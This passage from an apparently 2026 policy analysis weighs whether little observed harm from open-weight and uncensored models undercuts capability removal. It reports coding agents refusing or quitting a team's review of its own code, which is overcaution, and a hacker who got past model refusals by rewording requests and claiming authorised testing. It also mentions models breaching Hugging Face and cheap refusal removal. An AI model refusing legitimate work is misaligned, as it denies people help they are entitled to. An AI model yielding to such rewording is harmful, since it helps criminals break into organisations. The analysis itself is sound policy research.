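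*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. That fits the timeline, since the AI companies' review raised the alarm in August. But Amazon saw attacks from 17 October, four days before the PHP project released its fix, according to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

It is unclear how the first attackers learned of the flaws. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the attack and another company, Chainguard, for publishing repaired versions about six hours early. Chainguard's release came too late to explain attacks on 17 October. The attackers might have heard about the flaws in some other way or found them independently. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard said the company had found the flaws independently in one night, after hearing only that a problem in PHP was coming. It gave a frontier model little more than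 an instruction to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Lorenc didn't name the model, and the episode doesn't show that an open-weight model could have done the same.

Hundreds of sites went offline, many because their owners shut them down as a precaution until they could install the update. The Internet Archive was attacked and was briefly offline. Its staff used Claude to repair their older versions of PHP, then tested the repairs by running simulated attacks with models on their own computers. This defensive testing is the only use of locally run models that anyone has described in the PHP episode.

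Two flaws in GitLab, a system programmers use to store and manage code, also became public that month. Both could let an attacker run code on a GitLab server without an account. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that one flaw affected versions going back 12 years.

Hackers used the other flaw against Alpine Linux, a free operating system, but accounts differ on how far they got. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) says they exploited it, while *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attempt. Alpine rebuilt its GitLab server. It also found that updating GitLab hadn't been enough, because the flaw remained in the server's copy of the programming language Ruby. Arghire doesn't connect the attack with any AI tool.

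At the end of October, hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Lambert treats the theft cautiously as evidence about AI, because cryptocurrency companies had suffered large thefts for years. On 30 October, two months after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert named no attack that anyone had traced to an open-weight model. The tools used in the October attacks remain mostly unknown, so the attackers may have used an open-weight model, a closed one or none at all.

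### Biological and chemical weapons

The recent biological cases again come from Anthropic. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in one case, the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to spread more easily and evade immunity. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (CBS News, 2026) describes the users as scientists, which matters because most discussion of AI and biological weapons concerns novices.

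Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic made the weaker claim that the work could have supported biological weapons. Scientists sometimes do similar research to prepare for outbreaks, and applying for a grant is far from building a weapon. Claude also refused to help with this application. An uncensored model would not have refused, but no one other than the user would have known about the request.

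The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that earlier examples of biological misuse had mostly come from research settings rather than the real world. Most of the evidence on what models could do for an attacker, such as quiz scores and the trial with laboratory novices, comes from those settings.

The nearest thing to a terrorism case with an uncensored model is a claim made in a pro-Islamic State chat room. Someone there said they had used an "uncensored" AI to work out the type and amount of explosives needed to destroy a building they called Trump Tower. NPR attributes this to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors such groups. The person may have been boasting, and it isn't clear which model they used or whether its answer was correct.

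### Why the record is hard to read

Comparing the number of known cases for open and closed models can be very misleading, because the two are not equally easy to detect:

known cases = actual cases × share in which someone identifies the model

Suppose criminals commit 100 crimes with closed models and 100 with open-weight models. If closed-model developers detect 30% of the first group, and investigators identify an open-weight model in 1% of the second, the public will hear of 30 closed-model cases and one open-weight case. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But Anthropic could describe the Russian operation in detail because it had records of what the attackers asked Claude to do. The developer of a model that attackers run privately would not have those records.

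After a crime, investigators are unlikely to learn which model was used unless the attackers talk about their tools or police seize their computers. A stolen database looks the same whichever model helped to steal it, and a phishing message doesn't show which one wrote it. Anthropic also mentions publicly available programs, such as PentAGI, that link AI agents to carry out an attack step by step. Finding one on a victim's network would not necessarily reveal which model it used.

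The record may miss the most careful attackers. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. Some attackers still use closed models. The Russian group used Claude despite the monitoring, and one attacker linked to ShinyHunters spent about three weeks attacking other organisations using an AI account key stolen from a victim. An attacker who can use a closed model through another customer's account has less reason to use a weaker open one.

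Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026, just as the period covered by Anthropic's latest cases was ending, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November. So the most detailed account of AI-assisted crime covers almost no time in which attackers could download a model this good at hacking. Attackers also need time to learn to use a new model, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. The lack of known cases by early December is therefore only weak evidence about these two models. It is stronger evidence about older models, which people had been able to download and strip of their refusals for years.

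Some biases make the harm look larger. Companies that sell AI security have a commercial interest in alarming examples, as do closed developers, which compete with the makers of open-weight models. The same evidence can also reach the public several times. For example, a July 2026 letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cites a magazine report on AI Forensics' test of nine models, so it is a sign of political concern rather than a second finding. AI also makes it easy to produce attacks that look impressive but depend on unrealistic conditions. Silcock notes that some people made this criticism of the PHP attack, though the attacks Amazon saw suggest the danger was real.

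Even confirming that a criminal used an uncensored model would not show how much difference the model made. The offender might have succeeded with Claude, as the ShinyHunters criminals did, or without AI. That is less plausible for someone who makes child abuse images on a private computer because hosted services would block or report them.

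## Does small observed harm weaken the case for capability removal?

Since at least 2023, anyone willing to spend a little money has been able to remove the refusals from open-weight models, and thousands of uncensored copies are now free to download. Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty attack or a long national power cut, to one of these models. People who want fewer restrictions on open models and people who want stronger safeguards can both conclude that refusal training in open-weight models is not what has prevented catastrophe so far, but they disagree about whether this makes capability removal unnecessary or overdue.

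The shared conclusion has limits. Refusals may have stopped some people who asked an ordinary model once and then gave up. The conclusion also doesn't apply to closed models, where monitoring and bans back up the refusals. Sexual imagery from open-weight image generators already hurts many people, so the case for keeping the ability to make it out of those models doesn't depend on how anyone interprets an absence of catastrophes.

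### What else could have kept harm low

If refusals didn't prevent catastrophe, something else did, and what it was affects what is worth paying for.

| Possible reason for the lack of catastrophes | Implication for capability removal |
|---|---|
| The models were too weak to help much | It would have achieved little so far but becomes more valuable as models improve |
| Obstacles outside the model, such as laboratory work, stopped people | Strengthening those obstacles may be a better investment, unless models learn to help people past them |
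| Few people want to cause a catastrophe | Its value depends on how bad a single success would be |
| Attackers had equally good alternatives | One developer acting alone achieves little |
| Harm occurred, but nobody traced it to a model | The public record understates its value |

Observed harm seems to be small for different reasons in different fields. In biology, the trial with laboratory novices suggests that mid-2025 models gave limited help and that the practical work was hard. In hacking, criminals did well with closed models, so they had alternatives to open ones. Investigators can also rarely tell which model an attacker used. This could hide a model's part in a disaster, but people would still notice the disaster itself, such as a deadly epidemic.

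Several of these reasons probably apply at once, which makes a quiet record hard to project forward. A simple model multiplies them:

catastrophes per year = people who try × chance that the model's help is good enough × chance that everything else works

Suppose that ten people try each year, and that each has a 1% chance of getting good enough help and a 1% chance of overcoming the other obstacles. The expected rate is then 0.001 catastrophes a year, or one in a thousand years. If a better model raises the chance of good enough help to 50%, the rate rises to 0.05, or one in twenty years, even with the same number of attackers and the same other obstacles. These numbers are invented, but they show how a long period without a catastrophe can end because a single factor changed.

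### What three quiet years can rule out

Statisticians have a shortcut for judging how much an absence of events reveals. If catastrophes happen independently at a steady average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is:

*P*(none) = *e*^(−λ*T*)

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = −ln 0.05 ÷ *T* ≈ 3 ÷ *T*

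This is called the rule of three. In October 2023, a little over three years ago, researchers showed how cheaply anyone could remove refusals. With *T* = 3, the highest rate compatible with seeing no catastrophes is about one a year.

That doesn't make one a year a sensible estimate. Most people would have put the rate far lower before looking at the record, and they may have good reasons. But those reasons have to come from evidence outside the record, because three years without an event would be unsurprising at almost any rate under serious debate.

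| True average rate | Chance of no catastrophe in three years |
|---|---|
| One a year | 5% |
| One in 2 years | 22% |
| One in 10 years | 74% |
| One in 100 years | 97% |

If someone thinks that rates of one event in 10 years and one event in 100 years are equally likely, three years without an event should make them only slightly less worried. The probability of three such years is 0.74 at the higher rate and 0.97 at the lower one, so their probability for the higher rate should fall from 50% to 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.97), or about 43%.

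The record is even shorter for the newest models. GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, has been available for anyone to download for only about 100 days. By the rule of three, 100 days without a catastrophe is compatible with a rate of up to 11 a year. This calculation assumes a steady rate, but models have been improving quickly, so the absence of catastrophes in 2024 is poor evidence about the risk in 2027.

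The record is much more useful for testing claims about frequent harm. If catastrophic attacks had averaged one a month since the release of GLM-5.3, the chance of seeing none by early December would be only about 4%. If investigators could trace only three in ten such attacks to the model, the chance of no known case would rise to about 38%.

### Lambert's test of the warnings

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, has used the record this way to test specific warnings about hacking. Many date from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. *Monday AI Radar 21* includes an estimate that publishing the weights would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with a substantial chance of about a trillion. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos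 and misguided open-weight fearmongering* opposed the alarm at the time, but acknowledged that the danger to computer systems was more concrete than the biological risks people had feared from GPT-4.

In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, published on 6 October, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people feared, yet there was little public sign that its release had changed much. He also argued that if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more break-ins, but that existing trends would have sped up rather than jumped suddenly. In his view, people who warned of crippling attacks had made a falsifiable prediction and looked likely to be wrong.

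In *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, Blanco (2026) also reports that Lambert noted in the essay that public information links most existing AI-assisted attacks to closed models. Lambert admitted that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years.

The essay's call for predictions that events could refute was right, but six weeks was too short a test. Even if GLM-5.3 had been causing a catastrophic attack every month on average, the chance of seeing none in six weeks would have been roughly one in four.

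What happened after August also doesn't show what would have happened if these capabilities had been widely available in April. Mythos Preview's limited release gave defenders more than four months to find and fix flaws before a comparable open-weight model appeared, and Fasano and colleagues describe this head start as the purpose of the restriction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, which predates GLM-5.3's release, suggests that access restrictions were probably why the most capable models had done mostly good up to that point. If so, the caution that Lambert thought excessive accounts for part of the calm after August. This explanation is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction.

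After the severe software flaws and break-ins of October, Lambert asked on 30 October whether he had been wrong. He largely stood by the earlier essay but was "nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for what was coming, which he now described as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He thought the word still fitted for readers who already expected a difficult period. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not collapse.

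Lambert still saw reasons for optimism, since finding a flaw is only one step in an attack and the chaos had so far mostly affected organisations that run large digital products. He took a report that emergency security teams were under strain as a sign that the system was working, but it could equally mean that the system had little capacity left for a worse month.

Lambert's argument works well against the claim that one open release would quickly wreck the world's computer systems, but it is weaker against the case for capability removal. He was arguing against treating open models as too dangerous to exist, and a developer that removes a dangerous skill can still publish its model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that Anthropic supports "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". If governments adopt that standard, reliable capability removal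 could keep open releases legal. Six weeks of data on hacking also provide almost no evidence about biology, where an attack could take far longer to prepare.

### Equally good alternatives

A more general objection is that removing a capability from one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what already exists. An analyst first specifies the threat and works out what risk and defences would exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, how easily society could defend against the added risk, and how uncertain the answer is. When they applied this framework to earlier studies, they found that the research was mostly insufficient to establish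 the marginal risk.

One hacker's case shows why the comparison matters. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His prompts were often vague, and the models supplied much of the technical skill he lacked. He told them the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. The security firm OALABS Research identified him because he had edited his CV on a server he was using for attacks.

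This man didn't need an open-weight model, so removing hacking skill from one would not have stopped him. Uren thinks the man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own machine, and concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, objected on competitive grounds, seeing no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without refusing.

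These arguments are persuasive for a single developer and a skill that many models already have. They are less persuasive for a skill that only the newest models have, because a developer's choice then determines whether an open alternative exists. Open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by an estimated four to seven months, so for part of each year a leading open-weight developer's model may be better at hacking than any other model people can run privately. A closed model is also an imperfect substitute for an open one, since its developer can ban users and give their records to the police, although the Addis Ababa case shows that these powers can achieve little when the developer fails to notice the misuse.

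If developers assess marginal risk one at a time, each can correctly observe that its rivals have already published something similar, and none then has a reason to remove anything. Marginal risk is a sensible measure of what one release adds, but a government can't use it to judge whether everyone would be better off if all the leading developers removed a capability together.

### What defenders would lose

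Removing a capability also takes it away from people who would use it well. Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's models shows why cybersecurity defenders may need the capability.

In July 2026, the models got into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. They gained control of a machine, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

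The security team wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant giving a model many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The team first tried hosted models, which blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

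The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Its agents worked out the sequence of events, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials were sent outside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before they need it.

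Andrew Ng's team had similar trouble with routine work. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes asking two coding agents, one running Claude Fable 5 and the other GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, the team's open-source program. One stopped early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng campaigns for open models and doesn't report how many flaws the review found. Still, the refusals are hard to defend, since the team was checking its own code.

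Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But that experience is a stronger argument against capability removal than against refusal training. A defender whose model refuses a request can switch to an uncensored copy or ask the developer for special access. Neither option exists if the model never learned how attacks work, and the defender would have to teach it during an emergency.

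How much defenders would lose depends on whether developers can separate attack skills from defence skills. Recognising a malicious command in a log is a different task from writing a new exploit, so a narrow removal might preserve the first while weakening the second. Casper and colleagues list this separation as an open question for data filtering. Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't encouraging, because it kept the model useful but left most of its hacking skill in place.

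Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that wide access favours defenders overall because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation, so they gain less from a new tool. Saxe also points out that criminals have been able to write deceptive messages with AI for several years but haven't transformed their methods.

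These advantages only help defenders who use them. A large software company can scan its code every night, but a small hospital may take months to install a fix that already exists. The Addis Ababa hacker was also not a skilled attacker with little to gain. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, consider it plausible that better AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defence, and think this possibility is reason enough to act urgently.

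Defenders probably lose less in biology, where few users need the dangerous details, but a filter that is too broad would affect many more people.

### Patching and screening instead

Critics also argue that there are better uses for the money and attention. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert resources from upgrading vulnerable computer systems. Uren similarly wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-class model on their desk. Repairing a flaw prevents attackers from exploiting it with any model, including one whose developer removed no capabilities.

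DNA screening is a rough equivalent in biology. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. This puts the barrier at a physical step that a model can't perform by itself. Kapoor and Narayanan favour defences of this kind against specific risks, and name biological risk as one that needs investment.

The low cost of undoing a filter strengthens this objection. When someone can restore a protein model's missing ability for less than $100, a dollar spent on screening may well improve safety more than a dollar spent on filtering that model. The comparison is less clear for language models, whose missing abilities may be harder to restore.

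The measures may not compete for the same money, however. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the training computation, and an AI developer would pay for it. Hospitals, software companies and governments pay for most patching, so the money a developer saved by skipping filtering would not usually go towards it. The measures are more likely to compete for political attention, because a government that has just passed a law on AI models may feel it has dealt with the problem.

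Defences outside the model also have gaps. Screening works only if the suppliers an attacker can reach do it, and patching works only where someone installs the patch. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model could reduce the number of attempts that reach these defences, if attackers can't switch to another model.

### Deciding before the evidence exists

The main argument for investing in capability removal despite little observed harm is that most of the record concerns models much weaker than those of late 2026. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who generally argue that AI will affect society gradually, now say they underestimated how quickly AI abilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

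A sceptic can fairly object that, whatever happens with today's models, someone can always say the next ones will be different. People who make this argument can answer by saying in advance what would change their minds. For example, if a large trial found that novices with a leading model did no better at difficult laboratory work than novices without one, the case for filtering biology out of models at that level would become much weaker.

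Waiting for harm is risky with open-weight models because developers can't recall a release. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that problems with AI agents tend to become visible while the damage is still small, and they think recent incidents support this. But a developer who can't recall a model can act on such a warning only in the next release.

Filtering requires an even earlier decision, because the developer has to choose what to leave out before pretraining, when nobody can yet test how capable the model will be. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover a filter's failure only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to train the model again from scratch. Unlearning can be applied to a finished model and would take less compute than retraining, but a little further training usually undoes it. So if a finished model proves dangerous, its developer may have to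 choose between retraining it, publishing it anyway and keeping the weights private.

A developer who waits for a proven catastrophe before filtering will be too late for the model that caused it, and probably for the one already in training. But this doesn't justify filtering every subject that might someday be dangerous. Researchers can test filters on small models first, and a developer can offer a finished model as a hosted service before deciding whether to publish the weights.

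### An example with numbers

An expected-value calculation shows how these disagreements fit together. For each year of a model's use, let:

net benefit = *p* × *D* × *s* − *C* − *L*

*p* is the chance that someone causes a catastrophe with the model's help if the developer removes nothing, and *D* is the damage. *s* is the share of that risk that removal prevents. *C* is the cost of the removal, and *L* is the value that legitimate users lose. The share prevented depends on how many attackers have somewhere else to go and how many can restore what is missing:

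*s* = share with no equally good alternative × share of those who would not restore the capability

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose *p* is 1 in 200 and *D* is $100 billion, so the expected damage is $500 million a year. One attacker in five has no equally good alternative, and half of those would not restore the capability, so *s* is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Removal then prevents $50 million of that damage. If it costs $5 million and legitimate users lose $20 million, the net benefit is $25 million a year. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

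| Changed assumption | Damage prevented | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Catastrophe causes $1 trillion of damage | $500 million | $25 million | $475 million |
| Chance of catastrophe is 1 in 2,000 | $5 million | $25 million | −$20 million |
| Only 10% would not restore the capability | $10 million | $25 million | −$15 million |
| A rival publishes an equally capable model without removal | $0 | $25 million | −$25 million |
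| Legitimate users lose $200 million | $50 million | $205 million | −$155 million |

With the other figures unchanged, removal breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 400, or if removal prevents 5% of the risk. The result therefore depends heavily on almost everything people argue about. Cybersecurity resembles the last two rows because there are many alternatives and defenders lose a lot. A narrow subject in biology looks more like the original case, but only if attackers find it hard to restore the capability.

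If the rival also removed the capability, the two developers would together spend $50 million to prevent the original $50 million of damage. They would only break even, so cooperation isn't automatically worthwhile either. It would be worthwhile if each developer's cost fell or the risk were higher.

This calculation covers society as a whole. A developer's would look different because the developer pays for the filter and may lose customers, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A removal that benefits society by $25 million a year could therefore be a pure loss to the developer. A government might also reasonably pay more than the expected damage to avoid a disaster that kills many people, because that harm is hard to express in dollars.

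The harm record can't settle the yearly chance of catastrophe, which is the input people most often use it to estimate. If that chance is 1 in 200, the probability of three years without a catastrophe is 98.5%. If it is 1 in 2,000, the probability is 99.85%. The record would almost always look the same in both cases, yet removal is worthwhile at the higher risk and wasteful at the lower one. Researchers can learn more about the other inputs by measuring how much a filter hinders legitimate users and by paying skilled testers to try to restore what it removed.
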